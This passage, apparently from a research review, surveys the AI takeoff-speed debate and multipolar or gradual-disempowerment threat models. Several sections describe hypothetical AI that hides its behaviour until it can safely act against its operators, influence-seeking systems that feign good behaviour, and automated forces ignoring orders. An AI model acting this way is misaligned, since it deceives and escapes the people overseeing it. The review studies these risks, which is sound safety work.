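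The forecast could still matter to such people. The commenter on Adamczewski's essay thought that many of them put the chance of a jump below 50 percent, and that they might turn to other problems if a jump seemed even less likely. For them, the priority rested on the belief that a jump was likely enough to prepare for. There were also ways to prepare for a jump other than working on alignment. Christiano thought that clearer communication and better decision-making could make a jump substantially less likely.

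## When and why did researchers turn to continuous takeoff?

Christiano made the best-known case for continuous takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*, a blog post from February 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version is usually easier to make. He also argued that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If so, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

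In a fast takeoff, as Christiano described it, the world economy goes from growing 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. He expected AI that could produce 50 percent growth to come before AI that could produce 100 percent, probably by years rather than months or decades.

He applied the same reasoning to decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another group could have spent half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. If such AI is useful in war, the earlier group would also have a large military advantage, which it could use to seize what the later group had built.

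In a note announcing the essay, Christiano explained why this matters for strategy. He imagined people making decisions about AI in "a world where everything is already going crazy". He thought others imagined a world that still "looks kind of like 2018", in which one group is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A safety plan for Christiano's world has to allow for governments and rival companies that are already reacting to powerful AI, while a plan for the other world can concentrate on one project.

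In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander concluded that people who expect a slower takeoff should work less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on being able to steer governments and companies. We would expect this change if belief in a fast takeoff had made misalignment the first priority.

### The arguments for a jump

In his essay, Christiano also answered the main arguments for a sudden jump. Yudkowsky responded in September 2021, first with section-by-section comments and then in a live written discussion, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published later that year.

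Christiano thought the best argument for a jump was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has only about four times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet people have built nuclear reactors and spacecraft. If AI develops similarly, a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI might be nearly useless. But Christiano argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. He expected AI companies to find such changes early because they want useful systems. Alexander compares the human jump to that of a company with excellent products but no sales department. When it sets one up, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything.

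Yudkowsky thought Christiano had explained why the human jump might not repeat itself, but had not shown that AI would improve smoothly. Building a reactor takes many unrelated skills that no animal's ancestors needed. People can build one because a brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people happened to be general enough for nuclear physics. So a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce a huge gain in ability, and AI researchers might find such a change too.

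The disagreement is partly about how long researchers would overlook simple improvements to AI. A respondent in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks such changes obviously existed for chimps, since humans evolved, and asks whether people would fail to find similar ones for AI. Even smooth progress might be fast. Alexander notes that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian, and that the same share of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. He admits that the comparison is very forced.

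Another argument is that human-level AI depends on a missing insight, and that whoever finds it will leap ahead. Christiano thought technologies rarely develop this way. Yudkowsky's counterexamples included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and DeepMind's programs for playing the board game Go (AlphaGo) and predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold 2). Christiano answered that AlphaGo did so well because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had written the best programs. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars before AI became powerful enough to end the world, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer.

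Yudkowsky said investment on this scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, mainly because he expected regulation to limit what AI could earn. He also thought the money might go to the wrong place. The Wright brothers succeeded while most transport spending went to other machines, and an unusual AI prototype might also succeed with little of the total investment. Total investment is one of the few things in this dispute that people can observe before a takeoff is over, but they could not tell from it whether investors had missed the most important idea.

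Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In the 2021 discussion, he described progress whose doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If the pattern continued, the first four doublings would take 22.5 months, and all later ones would fit into about the next six weeks. Physical limits would presumably intervene, but the example shows how a takeoff could have no jump and still become too fast for institutions to follow.

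Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change can have a huge effect. He thought the mediocre stage might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one. Christiano replied that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If people need about a year to double AI's usefulness, AI would at first need about as long, not ten seconds. He thought a hard takeoff very likely, though, if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly changed course.

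Alexander found Christiano more convincing on this point. AI was probably already speeding up AI research a little by helping programmers write code. A sudden explosion would require a long gap in which better AI brought almost no extra help. Alexander thought anyone predicting such a gap needed specific evidence for it.

A related argument is that AI will improve radically once it crosses a threshold of generality, beyond which it can keep learning until it can do almost anything. Christiano replied that if generality is so useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so AI will cross the threshold while it is still weak. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but thought it proved little, because somebody might give the weak system a hundred times as much computing power, and Christiano had not shown that the system would then take years to become dangerous.

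Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether advances in AI would show up in economic growth. Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone, because regulation would delay useful products. For example, the world might end before governments approved AI that could already drive a car safely. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would block new factories, robots and solar panels. If Yudkowsky is right, a takeoff could count as fast under Christiano's test, which is based on world output, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly.

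For safety, a sudden change in an AI's behaviour may matter more than a sudden change in its abilities. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would not act against its operators, because they would catch it, but that an AI certain of hiding everything would. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best plan is to behave well for a year. In that case, weaker systems would come before the dangerous one, as Christiano expects, but they might give people little warning.

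### How often do technologies jump?

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both find historical examples to support their views. The research group AI Impacts tried to count jumps more systematically in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, first published in 2015 and last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers collected technologies that might have jumped, chose measures of progress and extrapolated the earlier trends. They expressed the size of a jump in years of progress at the old rate. In their example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so they arrived 95 years early.

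The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years "large". They called it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it. They investigated 38 trends:

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 15 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 12 |

The ten events that produced the large, robust jumps were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

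Twelve of 38 trends is 32 percent, but AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this is at best a rough upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess was that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 of 50, or 8 percent. Someone who replied to the essay thought even 8 percent might be too high.

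The count also depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if one expects ships to grow linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on an accelerating curve. Christiano saw AI as another step in a long acceleration of economic growth, so he might see an event as continuing the trend when someone else would call it a jump.

Only two of the trends concerned AI, which Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* is not very many. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that made important progress in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

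The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how smooth progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes were gradually becoming faster and flying further, but they could not shorten the crossing until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Yudkowsky similarly expects steady improvement in AI to have little effect until it crosses a threshold. Grace observes that the first intercontinental missiles also had to reach a minimum range, and that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump they caused. Yudkowsky replies, in a comment that Alexander quotes, that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, because nobody has watched another civilisation build it.

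Christiano's argument implies that jumps should be rare where many people are already trying hard to make progress. Grace's results fit this loosely. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. But she left open whether greater effort makes jumps less likely. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. The very sharp rise in spending may partly explain that jump. Christiano said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if investment in AI research went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

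The historical study probably didn't cause the turn to continuous takeoff, because its later results gave less support to continuity. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an earlier AI Impacts review from 2018, had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.) By 2020 the researchers had found 63 events that caused such jumps, many of them on unclear trends, and Grace wrote that jumps were "more common than I thought previously".

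In its 2018 review, AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI was especially likely to advance in a sudden jump, though it considered the question open. For example, AI is easy to copy, so a new system might quickly spread to millions of computers, but an audio player is just as easy to copy, and each copy usually replaces a program that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts also thought that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the importance of planning for such an advantage depends on how likely a discontinuity is. Kokotajlo challenged this the following year, arguing that a project could gain a decisive advantage during a continuous takeoff.

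### Rereading the older arguments

By 2019, people in AI safety had noticed that the case for their work was changing. Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace had kept the focus on alignment from *Superintelligence* but dropped its assumption of a sudden jump. Other writers had shifted from alignment to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought the newer arguments were less detailed than the older ones, and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential. A reader added that some of the newer worries still depended on sudden growth, since countries race partly because they expect an advantage from moving first.

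Adamczewski asked researchers which arguments actually motivated them. One reply is almost certainly by Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter and later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan. He was motivated most by the general argument that AI will have a very large impact, so people should try to make that impact good. He considered misalignment without a sudden jump a particularly important part of this. He had "no idea how likely the risks are" from misuse, war and competition. So in 2019 Shah could put misalignment first without assuming a sudden jump, partly because he knew less about the other risks.

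His summary of Adamczewski also explains why misalignment could still be dangerous without a jump. One AI has to be far ahead of the next-best AI to gain a decisive advantage, but AI systems in general only have to be far ahead of people to determine the future. Many evenly matched systems could therefore still leave people with little influence, a possibility that Christiano developed in his 2019 stories of failure.

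Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two claims that people had tended to treat as one. "Sudden emergence" means that human-level AI appears abruptly, and "explosive aftermath" means that progress becomes extremely fast once it exists. Garfinkel was more doubtful about sudden emergence. If human-level AI emerges gradually, people may have time to deal with some of its dangers first, even if explosive progress follows.

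In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), Sammy Martin used a similar distinction to argue that researchers had changed their minds less than it seemed, becoming less confident in a jump without abandoning the rest of the older view. The philosopher William MacAskill had said in an interview that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". This could be a bad sign, because people might have kept their conclusion after losing their reasons for it. Martin replied that the old argument about self-improvement still described what would happen after AI reached human level. Christiano had said in another interview that people working on alignment roughly agreed that progress would have "exploded" by then, though they disagreed about what would happen beforehand.

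Martin makes a good case that the technical forecasts had much in common. But governments and companies would have their chance to act in the years before human-level AI, so a change of opinion about those years could still be a good reason to change priorities.

Martin drew conclusions about how to do alignment research. If AI capability jumps, a weaker system can't reliably supervise the one that follows, so people need a method that gives an AI the right values in one attempt. If progress is continuous, each generation of AI can help people supervise a slightly stronger one, even when the generations come quickly. One reader went further and said that jumps determine which alignment methods will work, and that the length of the takeoff matters very little. Someone could therefore change methods in response to a new forecast and still consider misalignment the most important problem.

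In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's reply about chimpanzees. He expected that even fully resolving the debate would have relatively few implications for AI safety work, because Christiano's continuous takeoff was still much faster than any mainstream view predicted. If most of the field reasoned like Ngo, moving from Yudkowsky's forecast to Christiano's would not have changed its priorities much.

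### How large was the shift?

Christiano favored continuous takeoff before 2018. In his October 2014 comment on Grace's reading guide, he thought it "not too likely" that the value of AI research would suddenly soar, which he connected with a jump in capability. He also said he would be quite surprised if the world were still completely unprepared for conflict with AI by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He saw little reason to think AI was exceptional without rapid changes. These views resemble his 2018 picture, in which the world has begun to change before the most powerful AI arrives.

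So in 2018 Christiano published and developed a view he had held, at least in outline, for more than three years. The commercial success of language models can't explain his view, because he doubted there would be a jump before they were commercially important. What he thought earlier is less clear. He may have stopped believing in a jump before 2014, or never have believed in one.

Even Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, which surprised Alexander. At those odds, someone who thinks a sudden takeoff would be catastrophic could reasonably keep preparing for it.

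The best-documented positions and changes of mind are these:

| | Person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured gradual progress early** | Robin Hanson | Argued for it against Yudkowsky in 2008, as Alexander recounts |
| | Paul Christiano | Doubted abrupt change in the 2014 comment on Grace's guide |
| **Continued to expect a jump** | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Defended this view in the 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano |
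| | Rob Bensinger of MIRI | Told Martin that the disagreement was about whether a few breakthroughs or many small advances would lead to AGI |
| **Changed their minds on some point** | Richard Ngo | Made a small move towards very fast takeoff while writing *Continuing the takeoffs debate* |
| | Katja Grace | Came to think historical jumps were more common, according to her 2020 update |
| | Scott Alexander | Gave the chimpanzee comparison less weight because of Christiano's reply, as he wrote in 2022 |
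| **Did not rely on a jump, earlier view unclear** | Rohin Shah | Gave a broader reason for his work in the reply to Adamczewski |
| | Ben Garfinkel | Doubted sudden emergence in the essay by Garfinkel |

Clear converts to continuous takeoff are hard to find. Ngo moved slightly towards a faster takeoff, Grace's change concerned the history of technology, not AI itself, and Alexander changed his mind about one argument. Others may have become less confident in a jump without writing about it, as Martin believed many had. But opinion in a field can also appear to shift when people who already held a minority view become more influential. Opinion also moved in both directions. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, a 69 percent chance in 2022, slightly less than before the debate.

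Researchers disagreed about which view of takeoff AI progress supported. Yudkowsky thought the years from 2015 to 2020 had favoured his side of the argument with Hanson even more than he had expected. He said AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the language model GPT-3 had surprised believers in smooth progress. Christiano thought that any predictions about those years that one could draw from Yudkowsky's views had been "much more wrong than right". Recent progress alone therefore can't explain who turned to continuous takeoff, because people interpreted it according to what they already expected.

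Yudkowsky still expected a jump, but he had changed his mind about what would happen without one. In 2008 he thought people could then turn to making most AIs Friendly. In 2021 he considered a world in which many competitors reach powerful AI through a series of small innovations, and wrote, "I do think everybody still dies in this case". He thought developers might notice an early system trying to hide its behaviour but would be unable to fix it, and that if they stopped, somebody else would carry on. By then, he would probably have seen misalignment as the main danger even if he had stopped expecting a jump.

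## Do the multipolar and gradual accounts depend on slower takeoff?

A takeoff without a single winner could still end in disaster. Bostrom sketched one such ending in 2002, in which ruthless competitors slowly outgrow everyone else, and from 2019 other researchers described several more in detail. Expecting a fast takeoff was a good reason to ignore these accounts only if they depend on a slow one.

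The cause of the disaster in each account also matters, because even in a story with many AI systems, the damage may come from systems with the wrong goals rather than from competition.

### Many AIs with the wrong goals

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano told two stories of AI disaster, both set in a world that already uses AI widely. He thought disaster would probably not come from a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

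In one story, the problem is that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because trial and error can't settle that. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might end up hiding its failures and intimidating the people who complain. Companies that use it to raise profits might manipulate customers and capture regulators.

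For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the world became more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time.

The other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because it would need a good score to be deployed. If developers gave more responsibility to the systems that seemed well-behaved, they would reward the appearance of good behaviour.

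These systems might do useful work until society depended on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then make a few systems malfunction, and the disruption would push others into unfamiliar conditions, where they would malfunction too. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

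Both stories require AI to be in wide use before the disaster. Christiano thought this was less likely the faster the takeoff, and he expected a fast enough takeoff to look more like the picture he had rejected. But he thought the basic problems would be the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world", and that faster progress would make them worse. He was worried even if people had several years.

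The main cause in both stories is misalignment. Christiano presented them as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if we fail to get AI to try to do what its operators want. Competition makes the problems worse, because countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. But even a world with one government could choose bad measures of success or train an AI that only seemed obedient.

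In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Christiano compared the process to delegating work to 100 billion employees. Together they would be much more powerful than humanity, and people eventually could not take the work back.

Dropping the fast takeoff therefore changed how Christiano's catastrophe unfolds more than it changed the threat itself. The danger comes from many systems instead of one, and it builds up in companies and police forces instead of a laboratory. The main solution is still to learn how to give AI systems the right goals. The paper is therefore not evidence of a turn to structural risk, even though it is about many AIs.

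### Competition as the cause

Andrew Critch and David Krueger gave competition and interaction a larger role in their 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They urged researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting. They discussed the danger that automation might first put people out of work and eventually lead to human extinction. Such side effects could build up at any speed, and they depend on how systems and institutions affect one another as well as on each system's goals.

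Critch developed the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. If you want to keep one person away, it may be easier to change the group's plans than to persuade that person alone. Critch thought some dangers from AI might work similarly, in which case fixing or shutting down one system would not be enough.

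His main example is the *production web*, in which technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated companies then trade mainly with one another, because they can negotiate and deliver faster. Together they can mine, build and manufacture almost anything without outside help, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers.

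People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Industry eventually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

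Critch then changed the details of the scenario. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments require companies to report their activities in detail. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more remains.

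He also told a fast version, in which a company launches a digital currency and releases software for automated organisations that negotiate deals by email. By day 60 there are dozens of these organisations, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They give away houses and food, which makes governments slow to oppose them. Early in the second year, they begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day until its materials run out. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

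The production web therefore depends on having several competitors, not on a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would rule it out if the takeoff were local, meaning that one project got so far ahead that it had no rivals, but not if many organisations advanced quickly together. Critch thought runaway factories might be more likely with several competitors, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

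Speed matters more in Critch's example of a "flash war", in which two countries set their AI systems to retaliate automatically against any attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. A slower war would leave more time to make peace, although he thought it could still kill everyone if both sides kept building deadlier robots.

### Why would an aligned company harm its owners?

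Christiano objected in the comments that Critch had not explained why the companies stop serving their shareholders. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, it would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, since that would earn its owners the most. It would then spend the proceeds on whatever they wanted, which would presumably include food or oxygen if either ran short. Human businesses also compete to produce more, and Christiano thought most of what they make ends up as things people want. He concluded that the AI systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary way.

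Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating "very nearly aligned" as "aligned" is dangerous. The number 1 stays 1 when multiplied by itself a million times, but 0.9999 becomes almost zero.

He also described how a company's alignment might decline even though its AI follows instructions throughout. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they never agree to do so, and Critch suggested that antitrust law might be one reason.

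Christiano still considered this AI misaligned. An AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while moving ever further from what the board really wants is doing what alignment research is supposed to prevent. To that extent, they were disagreeing about the meaning of "misaligned".

They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. Suppose the average investor saves 99 percent of their income, and someone who spends more on human needs saves 95 percent. He estimated that the bigger spender's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his argument stronger. The fall depends on how many times larger the economy becomes, not on how long this takes, so a fast takeoff would reduce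 the bigger spender's share no more than a slow one with the same total growth.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought small advantages could matter early on. A group that valued efficiency above everything might make its country more productive, and rival countries might copy it to keep up. Christiano asked why such a group would outcompete people who cared about human wellbeing but also invested for the future. Critch suggested that the production-focused parts of different countries might cooperate with one another better than the countries themselves did.

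Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose out to one that charged for them. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. His reply shows that they could cooperate, but not why their cooperation would overwhelm the countries they belonged to.

Another participant, Carl Shulman, thought governments would step in. A few countries control most of the world's wealth and military power, and they have regulated companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders about the danger. But Shulman also thought competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures would gradually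 give up control and cause human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power.

One commenter offered an example that depends less on how one defines alignment. In it, political leaders let AI systems make military decisions because the systems perform well at other tasks. The systems honestly try to help but are bad at bargaining, and they recommend threats that lead to a war nobody wants. Shulman doubted that leaders would permanently hand such decisions to systems that could not foresee the risk. The commenter answered that leaders might do so under competitive pressure, before testing the systems properly.

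Nobody settled how hard it would be to keep checking an AI's alignment. If a small team could do it in a few days, an agreement between companies to do the checks might be enough, as Critch hoped. If the checks took nearly as much work as training the AI, the unsolved technical problem would matter more. No company in 2021 was run by AI of this kind, so neither side had direct evidence.

They also left open which kind of work should come first. Critch did not want Christiano to stop working on alignment, but thought a new researcher could do more good by studying cooperation, since companies already had reasons to make their products do what they wanted. Christiano still thought alignment was the easier way to make progress. Rohin Shah thought solving either problem would make the story much less likely. He slightly favoured alignment for technical researchers, but considered each person's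 interests more important. Christiano and Critch were both discussing a world with many competing companies, so they can't have set different priorities here because they disagreed about whether there would be a single winner.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider institutions more than individual companies. They use "alignment" for how well an economy, a culture or a state gives people what they want, as well as for the behaviour of AI systems. They make six claims:

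1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but this isn't automatic.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
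5. Problems in one system can make the others worse, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law in its favour.
6. If the systems drift far enough from what people want, humanity permanently loses its influence and perhaps its ability to survive.

In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. People earn money by working, and how they spend it influences what the economy produces. If AI did most of the work, they would lose their main source of income and much of this influence. Earlier machines mostly took over particular tasks and left people free to do others, but AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work.

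States also depend on people, who pay taxes and serve as officials, police and soldiers. As Drago and Laine also feared, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to serve its citizens. It could tax those companies and give everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes or work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people from the economy by making them more vulnerable to the state.

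In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the more severe one, AI-run industry competes for land and energy until people can't afford to live, even though the economy is richer than ever.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual progress in AI capability would be enough for this to happen, but they don't claim that progress has to be gradual. They also say that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system achieved the goals it was given. The main cause is that companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.

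Christiano's question to Critch applies here too, because obedient AI systems could warn their owners and help them organise. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that such help was the biggest reason for hope. But he said it might not be enough, because people sometimes see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the First World War. Governments might also, he said, keep the most obedient AI for themselves and give citizens versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

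Owning the AI companies might not protect people either. Duvenaud compared such owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument against people continuing to live on a small share of the economy's income. Christiano found the same gap in the production web, although Kulveit and colleagues give more reasons why property rights might weaken.

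*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) relies less on competition. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. In its example, set in 2035, fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed public trust, criminals use AI to break into household devices, and automated trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. This could happen without superintelligence, but only if the damage has enough time to build up. Because the causes include deliberate misuse and harms that worsen one another, solving misalignment alone would leave much of the danger.

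### What a fast takeoff would change

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people would most likely lose influence gradually for a while, perhaps until much of the military was automated. They would then probably lose power faster, such as through a coup or a takeover by some new kind of government. The gradual stage would make this faster loss easier to bring about, because people would have weaker connections to the state and understand less of what was happening. He added that the paper's point was that people might lose control even without the faster stage.

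Gradual disempowerment can therefore lead up to a sudden seizure of power as well as being an alternative to one. How a fast takeoff would affect each account depends on whether it left one project far ahead:

| Account | Several projects advance quickly | One project gets far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | The same failures, with less time to correct them | The same failures inside one laboratory |
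| Production web | Happens within a year or two, as in Critch's fast version | Loses the competition that drives it |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions replace people sooner | The AI or its owners may seize power before institutions have changed much |
| Accumulative risk | Little time for smaller harms to build up | A sudden takeover may come first |

Some of these entries go beyond what the authors wrote, but they show that the production web and gradual disempowerment could still happen in a fast takeoff if several projects kept pace with each other. The problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe might remain even if one project won. If the winning AI obeyed its owners, they would have just as little need for everyone else's work, though this would be power concentration and would no longer be gradual.

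A sudden jump could also help. Duvenaud thought that if everyone received much better AI on the same day, asked it how to benefit humanity and followed its advice, things would probably go very well. He expected instead that people would get better AI gradually, starting with the most powerful people, and would mostly use it for their own interests. The danger he described therefore depends partly on whether AI greatly improves people's ability to cooperate before they lose their influence, and less on how many years the takeoff lasts.

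A commenter on Critch's post thought competition between AI systems would be less dangerous in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because people would have to keep failing to coordinate for years despite clear warnings. But the commenter thought a slow takeoff would reduce the danger from a single AI much more. If so, someone who stopped expecting a fast takeoff could reasonably give structural risk higher priority while also thinking it had become less likely.

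### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual accounts leave out much of what people would do. Jedlička criticizes mainly Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group, for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that would slow it down, and for treating the public too much like spectators.

New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. Society could split between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their jobs or independence because of it.

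Countries may also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has more control over companies. Jedlička therefore doubts that every country would follow the same path to a global and permanent loss of human influence.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. For example, if enough people believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they might force governments to stop its development and so help prevent the outcome they expected.

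The best reply is that several of these accounts include resistance but give reasons why it might fail. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would generally be poorly directed. In one version of Critch's production web, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but shutting them down would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no practical way to do so.

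Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and work together to stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that police with advanced AI might predict and prevent protests. They recommend limits on what AI may own or decide, but warn that a country adopting such limits alone could lose power to countries that didn't. Different national policies would therefore protect people only if the more cautious countries could keep up with the others or persuade them to adopt limits too.

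This reply is stronger for the later stages than for the early ones. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders while they are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues' own reasoning implies that resistance is most likely to succeed before AI has replaced most people. Kulveit and colleagues show why resistance might fail, but not that it probably would.

Jedlička also concedes that governments might suppress a revolt and come out of it stronger, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before any major unrest began. Timing would then be crucial, because a slow takeoff would give people more years to notice what was happening and organise while their work still mattered. In a fast takeoff, companies and armies might stop needing them before a protest movement could form.

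## Were the authors of these accounts insiders or newcomers?

Someone who published a gradual account of disaster in 2019 may have stopped expecting a fast takeoff the year before, or may never have expected one. Only authors who once held the belief can support the prediction that giving it up changed people's priorities. To tell the two groups apart, we need to know when each author entered the field, what they believed about takeoff, and why they say they took up the subject.

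An author counts as an insider if they were publicly working on risks from advanced AI before 2018, through a publication, a job or an organisation. Work on machine learning, economics or international politics doesn't count by itself. Authors with no known work on these risks before 2018 count only as probable newcomers, because some may have followed the debate privately for years.

### Multipolar accounts before 2018

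Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea of gradual disempowerment to several earlier works, starting with Bostrom's 2002 concept of a "whimper". In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition limits what societies can do in the long run, even if people are free for a while to make uncompetitive choices. That paper was about technology in general. Dafoe applied the same kind of reasoning to AI in 2019, when he and Zwetsloot introduced structural risk.

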